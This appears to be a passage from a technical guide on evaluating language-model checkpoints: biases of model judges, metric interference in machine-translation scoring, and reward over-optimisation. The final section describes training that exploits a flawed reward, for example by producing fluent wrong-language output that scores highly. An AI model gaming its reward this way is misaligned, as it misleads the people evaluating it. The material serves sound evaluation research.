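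$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\big), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes 20 extra tokens matter more when the answers are short. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, *z* is 0.02, and for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33. The votes determine both the strengths and *γ*, the effect of length. Similar terms covered headings, bold text and lists.

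Length had the largest effect of these features. With all of them in the model, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added tone and emojis, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking. Its coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times the one for headings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, since people may favour whichever answer appears sooner. An evaluator running a private comparison can avoid that problem by showing both finished answers at once.

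### Swapping the order

The simplest check on a model judge is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times, and a reversed verdict counts as a tie. The evaluator should also report how often the verdict reversed.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four open model families judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. Every family judged every pairing in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, with rates ranging from 42.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 78.8% for Gemma 2.

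Ordinary inconsistency can't produce a reversal rate as high as Gemma's. If a judge prefers one of two answers and picks it with probability *p* each time, swapping their order reverses its verdict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q* reverses its verdict with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Gemma's rate fits a *q* of about 0.88.

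Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no order bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The test used pairs of identical answers and measured bias as the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, which was never above 0.04. The judges were mostly stronger than those in the other study, but the test was also easier, because a judge can see that two identical answers deserve a tie. It is weak evidence about order bias between answers that differ but are nearly equal in quality, as is usual with two checkpoints, so evaluators should measure the reversal rate on their own pairs.

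Counting verdicts that reverse when the responses are swapped as ties removes the order bias but also hides real preferences. If half the verdicts reverse and the new checkpoint wins 65% of the rest, its overall win rate is only 57.5%, with each tie counted as half a win. The 65% isn't a reliable estimate for all pairs either, because the pairs with stable verdicts are probably those with the clearest differences.

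### Length-controlled win rates

Soumik also measured length bias, using 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and meant to be no better. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. A length correction therefore has to be fitted to each judge. When the shorter answer had been cut and lacked real content, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

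The simplest way to control for length is to compare answers of similar length. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs.

| New answer's length | Pairs | New checkpoint's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% longer than the old answer | 600 | 408 | 68% |
| Within 10% of the old answer | 300 | 156 | 52% |
| More than 10% shorter than the old answer | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

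The new checkpoint wins 60% of all pairs but only 52% of the length-matched pairs. With 300 matched pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 58%, so the matched result is consistent with no preference or a modest one. The matched pairs may also be unrepresentative. If the two checkpoints write equally long answers mainly to short factual questions, the 52% describes only those questions.

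Regression uses all the pairs instead. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. For one model and one baseline, their formula comes to

$$P(\text{new wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \varphi \tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right) + \psi\, g_x\right)$$

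Here *d* is the new answer's length minus the old one's, *s* is the standard deviation of *d* over all prompts, and *g_x* is the difficulty of prompt *x*, estimated from many models. The function tanh flattens toward −1 and 1, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator fits *θ*, *φ* and *ψ* to the judge's verdicts, sets *d* to zero, and averages the predicted probabilities over the prompts.

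In the invented example, suppose the longer answers have 100 more words, the shorter ones have 100 fewer, and the rest are equal in length. Then *s* is 67 words and tanh(100/67) is 0.90. Without the difficulty term, the best fit has *θ* ≈ 0.08 and *φ* ≈ 0.74. The model predicts a win rate of *σ*(0.08 + 0.74 × 0.90), or 68%, when the new answer is longer. With the length term set to zero, it predicts *σ*(0.08), or 52%.

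Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. After the correction, its win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the improvement could be chance (*p* = 0.07).

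The correction isn't complete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. Some of that difference may reflect a real change in quality, because answers that are too short lose content. Deliberate manipulation can have a larger effect. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of *φ* lowered it to 12.2%.

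A similar problem arises without manipulation if the new checkpoint's answers are nearly always longer. Few pairs are then matched in length, so the regression has to extrapolate to estimate the preference at equal length. Generating new answers from both checkpoints under the same word limit and judging those is safer, although this tests how well the checkpoints write under a limit that may not apply in use.

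### Stripping the formatting

An evaluator can test the effect of formatting by using a script to remove heading, bold and list markup from both answers without changing the words, then running the judge again. The two Tülu 3 answers about RLHF, one in plain paragraphs and one with numbered points, would be good candidates.

Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, lists and bold. On a scale where 0 means no preference and positive scores favour markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The human sample is small, but it suggests that most of these judges value formatting more than readers do.

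Reward models can have the same bias. *From Lists to Emojis* found that preference models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data can cause a significant bias. A judge with the same bias would then overstate the gain from training.

Removing the formatting can also damage an answer, for example by turning a readable table into a string of numbers. In such cases, putting both answers into the same layout is better.

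### Changing the model family

A model judge may also favour answers from its own family. This bias is easy to mismeasure because a strong model's answers should win often even with an unbiased judge. Awuni and colleagues kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge. The table shows each family's share of wins, counting ties and reversed verdicts as half a win. No model judged its own answers, so same-family verdicts came from another model in the family.

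| Candidate | Judge from the same family | Average of the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 |

Every model family won more often with its own judge than with the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Even Yi's judge favored its own family, giving Yi slightly less than half the wins when the other judges gave it 42%. The more obvious method, comparing how each judge treats its own family and the others, made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The researchers also added human judgments of quality to the analysis, which were available for some of the pairs, but these didn't explain the effect.

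Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. The judges gave the words in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave the words in other answers. Adding word probability to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%, though this correlation can't show that familiarity was the cause. Familiarity is a particular concern when comparing two checkpoints. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, DPO made stories more predictable to the family's trained model, so a judge from that family might prefer the DPO checkpoint even if both wrote equally well.

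Other studies found a less uniform pattern. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges' scores with human ratings of 5,364 answers and estimated how much a judge added to its own answers' scores beyond what the human ratings would predict. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, GPT and Claude judges also overrated answers from other models in their families, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that its judges passed their own family's answers more often. Its judges used fixed safety criteria, which may leave less room for taste than an open question about which answer is better.

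An evaluator should use at least one judge from a model family that didn't supply the checkpoint's base model, training answers or preference labels. If the new checkpoint wins 60% of comparisons with a related judge and 52% with several unrelated ones, the 8-point difference suggests that the related judge favours it. Unrelated judges can still all favour longer answers or lists, so the other tests are needed even when these judges agree.

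### What people and models reward

The tests above examine one feature at a time. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, introduced a method called PROFILE that compares many at once. They measured 13 features, including length, fluency, invented facts and whether a summary kept the original's intent. For each feature, they counted the pairs in which the preferred text had more of it (*C*), the pairs in which it had less (*D*), and ties (*T*), and calculated

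$$\text{factor score} = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T}$$

The researchers applied this to human choices on three datasets and to models in two roles. The models wrote answers meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5 and, as judges, chose between existing answers.

In summarization, people cared most about keeping the original's intent (factor score 0.60) and its level of formality (0.59). When GPT-4o wrote summaries, the ones meant to score higher were almost always longer (0.98 for length). They also used more words that weren't in the source, whereas people tended to prefer fewer. When GPT-4o judged summaries, it ranked the features much as people did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82 between the two rankings, compared with 0.16 when it wrote. A model's wordy writing is therefore poor evidence that it prefers wordiness when judging, so evaluators have to test the judging itself.

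A judge can match the human ranking more closely without agreeing more often with people's choices. Mixtral and a version of Tülu 2.5 both agreed with people on only about 52% of the summary pairs, though their τ values were 0.24 and 0.51. GPT-4o agreed on 78%, but it also measured many of the features, so its errors may have affected the comparison. The method can still help improve a judge. When the researchers told Tülu 2.5 about a feature that it weighted differently from people, its agreement with them rose from 53% to 58% on a sample of 200 pairs. Guidance on a random feature made almost no difference.

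### How often model judges agree with people

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of model judges in several languages. The judges received the same instructions as human annotators and scored the same outputs. For open-ended writing, both scored answers from 16 systems in 10 languages for naturalness, coherence and how well they followed the instructions.

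On the open-ended task, Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 ordered 95% of the system pairs as people did, but the best agreement on individual answers was only 57%, measured by calibrated accuracy. For summaries of reviews written in several languages, the best figures were 91% for system pairs and 51% for individual summaries. Small judges did much worse. Mistral 7B ordered 55% of the open-ended system pairs as people did, which is barely better than chance.

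The 95% figure is probably too optimistic for comparing two checkpoints. The systems' average human scores ranged from 4.27 to 6.13 on a seven-point scale, so many pairs were easy to order, but the ten best systems were within 0.26 points of each other. Judges agreed with people least about naturalness, where the systems differed most. On summaries, GPT-4.1 gave perfect marks to nearly all the outputs of between four and nine systems, and a judge that does this can't tell two good checkpoints apart. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement about systems came from superficial properties of the text rather than the criteria the judges were supposed to apply.

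Better prompting helps somewhat. Soumik had judges score each answer on five criteria and explain their reasoning, then repeated the process with the answers in the opposite order. Agreement with human votes on 400 chatbot comparisons rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71%, the highest in the study. People also disagree with each other. The two annotators whose labels Awuni and colleagues used gave the same verdict on 66.5% of pairs. The judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better, but evaluators can only find out by collecting some human judgments on the checkpoints they are evaluating.

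### When the feature is part of the quality

Controlling for length can also remove real differences in quality. In the invented example, the 600 longer answers might have won because of padding or because they included a warning that the old checkpoint left out, and the table would look the same either way. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association practically disappeared once they accounted for human ratings. The judges therefore favored length no more than people did, although people may have favored it too much.

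Lambert argues that longer answers can be a real improvement. Training made the chatbot Starling Beta give longer answers and moved it up ten places in Chatbot Arena, and Lambert thinks the added length helped the raters. But Lambert notes that long answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly.

Editing the answers can separate the two cases better than a regression can. An editor who doesn't know which checkpoint wrote which answer cuts repetition and filler from both, keeps all the useful information, and returns them to the judge. The new checkpoint's advantage should disappear if it came from padding, but survive if it came from the missing warning, even though the new answer is still longer.

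The editor and anyone deciding which features to control for need to know what counts as useful. A task brief, written before anyone sees the results, can define this. It should state who will read the text and why, what the text must contain, any limits on length or layout, and which errors are serious. *PROFILE* found that people cared most about intent and formality in summaries, but in the other two tasks they cared most about whether the answer addressed the question. This suggests that each task needs its own brief.

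For a translated drug leaflet, the brief would require the same warnings, degree of certainty and headings as the original. An added explanation would be an error, even if readers liked it. For a chat assistant that helps people cook, numbered steps may be part of a good answer, and stripping them out would penalise the better checkpoint. If the brief sets a limit of 100 words, the evaluator shouldn't control for length, because that would excuse the checkpoint that broke the limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* recommends putting such limits in the prompt, since many requests don't specify the length of the answer.

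## Checking whether the evaluation metric is tied to the training signal

A metric that usually agrees with people can still overrate a checkpoint if developers used that metric to produce it. In the CPO experiments, for example, CometKiwi and XCOMET ranked the training pairs and later scored the trained model. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference, which occurs when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a model's outputs and to score them. Interference is direct if the metric chooses among finished outputs when the model is in use, and indirect if it influences the model's weights by filtering the training data, ranking preference pairs or serving as a reward.

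### How selection inflates a score

Direct interference is easier to study because the model's weights stay fixed, so training can't explain any difference in the outputs. A researcher samples many translations from one model, uses a metric to pick the best-scoring one, and compares it with the model's ordinary output.

A QE metric can simply return the candidate that it scores highest. A metric that needs a reference can choose through minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which uses the other candidates as stand-in references. With candidates *y₁* to *yₙ* and a metric *u*, MBR decoding returns

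$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y_i}\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

Suppose a model produces three candidates, and only the first keeps the word "not" in a doctor's instruction about a medicine. The metric scores the first and second candidates as 0.9 similar, the second and third as 0.9, and the first and third as 0.8. The second candidate wins because its average similarity to the others is 0.90, against 0.85 for each of the other two. It wins despite omitting "not" because the metric compared the candidates only with each other, not with the source, and two of the three had the same error.

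Choosing the highest score selects for the metric's errors as well as for good translations. If scores are roughly normally distributed, choosing the best of *n* candidates by metric *m* changes any other score *s*, relative to its average over the candidates, by

$$\mathbb{E}[s(\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}[s] = k_n\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,m)}{\sigma_m}$$

Here *σₘ* is the standard deviation of *m*, and *kₙ* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.6 for 128 candidates. As in preference training, the sign of the covariance determines whether the other score rises or falls.

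In an invented example, true quality has a variance of 1. Each metric equals quality plus an error unrelated to quality. The selecting metric's error has a variance of 3, so *σₘ* is 2.

| Score | Covariance of its error with the selecting metric's error | Change after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting metric | 3 | +5.2 |
| Related metric | 2 | +3.9 |
| Unrelated metric | 0 | +1.3 |
| Metric with opposite errors | −1.5 | −0.65 |
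| True quality | – | +1.3 |

The related metric shows three times the real gain, so a rise in its score is weak evidence of improvement. The metric with opposite errors falls even though quality improved. A lexical metric might fall in this way if the metric used for selection overrates unusual wording.

These changes are relative to an average candidate. Researchers often compare with greedy decoding instead. It takes the most probable token at each step and tends to translate better than a random sample, so a small real gain can disappear in that comparison.

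### Human ratings of the selected translations

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) sampled 128 translations of each source segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with many different metrics. The table shows some of the average scores over 14 language pairs.

| Selected by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
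|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Translations scored best on the metric used to select them. Selecting with MetricX also raised XCOMET-XXL by 3.2 points, so a developer who checked the result with XCOMET-XXL would have seen a clear improvement. But chrF fell by 6.9 points, and the automatic scores alone can't show which metric was right.

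Raters marked errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs. They used the MQM protocol, in which each error adds penalty points, and one rater scored all the translations of a given segment. Selecting translations by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. It was significantly worse in four cases, including MetricX selection for Chinese–English. In Chinese–English user reviews, MetricX selection cut the average fluency penalty from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36.

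In one of the Chinese segments, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave it ten penalty points for accuracy, yet its MetricX error score was 0.259, compared with 0.659 for the greedy translation. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that MBR decoding favours fluent inventions like this one when many candidates contain them.

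CometKiwi and COMET-22 both scored the out-of-stock translation below the greedy one, which suggests combining metrics. The researchers ranked the candidates with each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. The best of these ensembles significantly outperformed greedy decoding overall and had the lowest penalty in five of the six language pairs. XCOMET-XXL scored the ensemble's translations within half a point of those selected by MetricX alone, so it did not detect the improvement.

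The study used one translation model and one rater per translation. Earlier studies found that people did prefer translations selected by a single metric, and Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection used to help mainly by improving fluency, which newer models need less.

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, also found a real gain from using a single metric. They used CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models. Four bilingual annotators then rated 50 English–Japanese segments for each model size. The average rating rose from 45.7 to 62.2 out of 100 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the 72-billion-parameter model. But their baseline was a single random sample instead of the greedy output, which probably explains some of the difference from the other study. So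 an inflated score can accompany a real improvement, no improvement or a loss.

### Changes segment by segment

Pombal and colleagues tested both kinds of interference. For the indirect kind, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen at random or by a QE metric. In English–Chinese, nearly every score was better with a QE filter than with random selection, and BLEU rose from 21.7 to between 23.1 and 26.2. But the metrics disagreed about which filter was best. CometKiwi scored the model trained on its own selection at 73.0 and the one trained on MetricX's at 72.1, while the QE version of MetricX ranked them in the opposite order. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that filtering helped than that any particular filter was best.

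Direct interference produced larger disagreements. The table shows English–Chinese results for the translation model Tower-v2-7B, using MBR decoding over 20 candidates. BLEURT is another learned metric.

| Selected by | COMET-22 | BLEURT | XCOMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
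| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

In one language direction, selecting translations by COMET-22 slightly lowered their BLEURT scores, and selecting by BLEURT slightly lowered their COMET-22 scores. In the other three directions, selecting by any learned metric raised the scores on the other learned metrics. Errors shared by the metrics would also produce this pattern.

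The researchers then compared two ways of improving on the 7-billion-parameter model's greedy output, either using the 70-billion-parameter version or keeping the small model and selecting with COMET-22. For every segment, they plotted the change in COMET-22 against the change in chrF. The two scores moved in the same direction in more than 70% of segments with the larger model and in about 63% with COMET-22 selection. With selection, COMET-22 rose while chrF fell in roughly a third of segments, and it tended to rise even where chrF stayed the same. Selection by BLEURT shifted COMET-22 in the same way, though less strongly, so replacing the selecting metric with a related one reduces the problem but does not remove it.

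chrF might have been the metric at fault, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison with human scores from WMT 2024. They looked at a Tower system that had used COMET-22 for selection and at GPT-4, which people rated best for English–Chinese. The relation between COMET-22 and human scores was distorted for Tower in much the same way.

Language-model judges also cause interference. Prometheus 2, an open model trained to judge text, gave greedy Chinese–English translations an average score of 3.54 and the translations it selected 4.06. But on the selected translations, COMET-22 fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. InstructScore, a second judge, also scored the translations it selected much better, and the other metrics fell again.

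Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort evaluation more than indirect interference, which fits their results for data filtering. That expectation may not hold for reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues reproduced the MT-R1-Zero recipe with a larger CometKiwi model as the reward. They compared it on English–Chinese with selection, which can return only translations that the unchanged model already produces. Selection raised XCOMET from 73.6 to 79.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model and left BLEU at about 35. Reinforcement learning reached 78.0 on XCOMET, but BLEU was only 27.8. Unlike selection, training can make the model write in ways it almost never did before.

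### Two public rankings

WMT ranks the competing systems automatically before people rate them, and in 2024 and 2025 the system that led the automatic ranking did worse in the human ratings. In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B came first automatically in all 11 language pairs. Human raters put it among the winners in eight, one fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, say this is probably because Tower chose its translations with COMET, which the organisers also used for ranking. Pombal and colleagues specify that the ranking combined MetricX with CometKiwi, a metric related to the one Tower had used.

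The WMT organisers used a broader set of automatic scores in 2025. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* reports that, for most language pairs, they averaged scores from MetricX, XCOMET, CometKiwi and two prompted judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. They hoped the judges would be less biased towards systems that use metrics for selection, but some teams had used the same judging prompt as a training reward.

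At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, led the automatic ranking in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human results. The table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, in five of those 15 pairs. Scores are out of 100, and the ranks include the human translation as a competitor where there was one.

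| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's range of ranks included first place in only two of the 15 pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean. It was still strong for its size, winning 10 language pairs among open models with at most 20 billion parameters. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that its training caused the gap between the two rankings. Its reward combined a larger version of XCOMET with the organisers' judging prompt, run on DeepSeek V3. Both were closely related to metrics in the ranking, but not identical to them.

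Interference can't explain every case. For English–Maasai, the organisers based the automatic ranking on chrF++ alone, a variant of chrF that also counts words. Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first in that ranking and sixth in the human one. All the Maasai translations scored below 10 out of 100, so neither ranking means much. When translating into Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead. QE metrics usually fail to detect this because their input doesn't specify the target language.

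Interference also affected systems other than the leader. Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding, and the organisers had supplied CometKiwi scores to help competitors filter the training data. The automatic ranking also helped to decide which systems people would rate, so one system's inflated score could keep another from receiving human evaluation. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned instead to have people evaluate all systems except broken outliers, and to stop releasing preliminary automatic results.

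### Correcting the score

Pombal and colleagues used the Tower case to test a correction called MINTADJUST, which estimates the score that the interfering metric would have given if it had played no part in producing the translation. The evaluator first collects translations from a system that didn't use the metric and scores them with that metric and several others. The evaluator then trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the interfering metric's score from the other scores, and replaces that metric's scores for every competing system with the forest's predictions. If translations with a certain combination of chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores normally get 85 from COMET-22, a Tower translation with the same combination gets about 85, even if COMET-22 gave it 88.

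The researchers used soft pairwise accuracy to check the corrected scores against human ratings in all the WMT 2024 system pairs that included Tower. MINTADJUST and uncorrected COMET-22 both reached 0.828. When Tower's opponents were only GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, MINTADJUST reached 0.685 and COMET-22 0.678, a very small gain from only about 30 system pairs. Switching to another single metric didn't help either. Over all the pairs, XCOMET reached 0.820, MetricX 0.822 and chrF only 0.596.

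A version of MINTADJUST that used only reference-based metrics as inputs and learned from all the other systems did better, with 0.866. But it was the best of 18 versions the researchers tried on the same data, so part of its lead may be luck. A plain average of the reference-based metrics, rescaled and combined segment by segment, reached 0.846 without any training. An evaluator could reasonably start with the average. Neither method removes an error that all the input metrics share.

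### Checking a comparison of two checkpoints

An evaluator should start by listing every metric and judge that influenced either checkpoint, whether through data filtering, ranking of preference pairs, rewards, the decision of when to stop training, or selection among outputs. The list should also include close relatives, such as metrics trained on the same human ratings or judges built on the same language model. For the CPO experiments, the list would contain CometKiwi and XCOMET, plus COMET-22 as a relative, so the small rise in COMET-22 is weak evidence of better translation. Developers of closed models rarely publish enough to complete such a list. When they don't, the evaluator should treat the common learned metrics as suspect.

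Both checkpoints should generate outputs the same way, without using a metric to select among them unless the product does so too. Without selection, the metric can influence the outputs only through training. At least one score should come from a different kind of measure than the training signal, such as a lexical metric or a prompted judge from an unrelated model family.

The next step is to plot the change in the suspect metric against the change in a lexical metric for each segment. The plot needs a control, such as a comparison between the old checkpoint and a larger model developed without the suspect metric. If the suspect metric rises on segments where the lexical score stays the same, and this happens much more than in the control, interference is likely. The new checkpoint could also have improved in ways the lexical metric doesn't capture, so someone has to read a sample of the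 segments where the two scores disagree.

Falling lexical scores are a useful warning when the outputs contain text that no good translation would. When Tan and colleagues used CometKiwi to select English–Icelandic translations, BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every Qwen2.5 model they tested except the largest, while all the learned metrics rose. The selected translations were full of words from irrelevant languages, including Chinese.

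The same warning would have been misleading in English–Japanese. The annotators rated the 7-billion-parameter model with selection at 67.4 and the 14-billion-parameter model without it at 60.2, yet small models never overtook larger ones in BLEU or chrF++. An ensemble that Kovacs and colleagues built without lexical metrics also lowered average chrF, from 57.2 to 55.1, although raters found it better than greedy decoding on English–German news, reviews and speech. For the Chinese–English translations rated in that study, chrF had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the human scores, compared with 0.34 for a version of XCOMET.

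An evaluator should therefore read the segments whose lexical scores fell the most beside their sources, since these are more informative than the size of the fall. If the segments are accurate paraphrases, the evaluator should not reject the new checkpoint because of its lower lexical score, or accept it because of its higher score from a metric on the list.

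## Checking whether training exploited its reward

Training against a reward can improve a model for a while and then make it worse, even as the reward keeps rising. Researchers call the later phase over-optimisation. An evaluator can't tell from the reward alone whether the final checkpoint has reached that phase, and so needs other evidence, preferably from checkpoints saved during training.

### Why quality can peak

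In an invented example, the old checkpoint has three possible outputs for a sentence it has to translate.

| Output | Old probability | Quality | Reward | Lexical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but awkward | 0.600 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Correct and natural | 0.399 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Fluent, in the wrong language | 0.001 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The reward is accurate for the first two outputs and badly wrong for the third. As before, training multiplies each probability by exp(*λr*) and rescales. The averages then change as follows.

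| *λ* | Reward | Quality | Lexical score | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 46 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 35 | 12% |
| 3 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 20 | 50% |
| 4 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 88% |

Training at first mostly replaces awkward translations with natural ones, but later it replaces natural translations with text in the wrong language. Testing the reward on a few hundred of the old checkpoint's outputs would probably miss the fault, because the wrong-language output appears only once in a thousand samples. The final checkpoint may also be better than the old one but worse than a checkpoint from earlier in training, as at *λ* = 2.

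### Human judgments of over-optimised summaries

The first clear evidence from human judges came from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned language models on Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries, then trained the models further with RLHF, using a KL penalty.

People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences won about 70% of its comparisons with the posters' summaries, and about 65% after a regression removed the effect of length. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The models trained on preferences had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones, so ROUGE and the reward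 disagreed, and people's judgments matched the reward.

The researchers then varied the KL penalty, using an earlier version of the reward model, and had people compare each resulting model's summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, human preference fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as the reward rose. The finished models had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from their starting points. One over-optimised model reached 250, and its summaries were long and full of oddities, though they still gave the gist of the posts.

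ROUGE can also be over-optimised. Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from the supervised model and selected the best one by either ROUGE or reward. As the number of samples grew, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with reward. A reference metric is therefore useful for detecting over-optimisation only if it had no part in the training.

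Simple tests exposed some of the reward models' weaknesses. For stories about embarrassing mistakes, where the writer wasn't asking for advice, the smaller model scored the reference summary higher with "What should I do?" added to the end about two-thirds of the time. The larger model usually scored the unaltered summary higher, but about 42% of the time it scored a post's title pasted twice above the title alone.

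### How far training can go

Human judgments are too expensive to map the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised language models against those smaller models. They could then measure the gold score at every stage.

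Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-reward output among *n*, and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants *α* and *β* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and *d* = exp(*α*/*β* − 1). For best-of-*n*, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

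Gao and colleagues show that if the error in the reward is independent of quality and normally distributed, expected quality keeps rising with the reward, only more slowly. For expected quality to peak and then fall, the error must be of a different kind, such as one concentrated in the outputs with the highest rewards.

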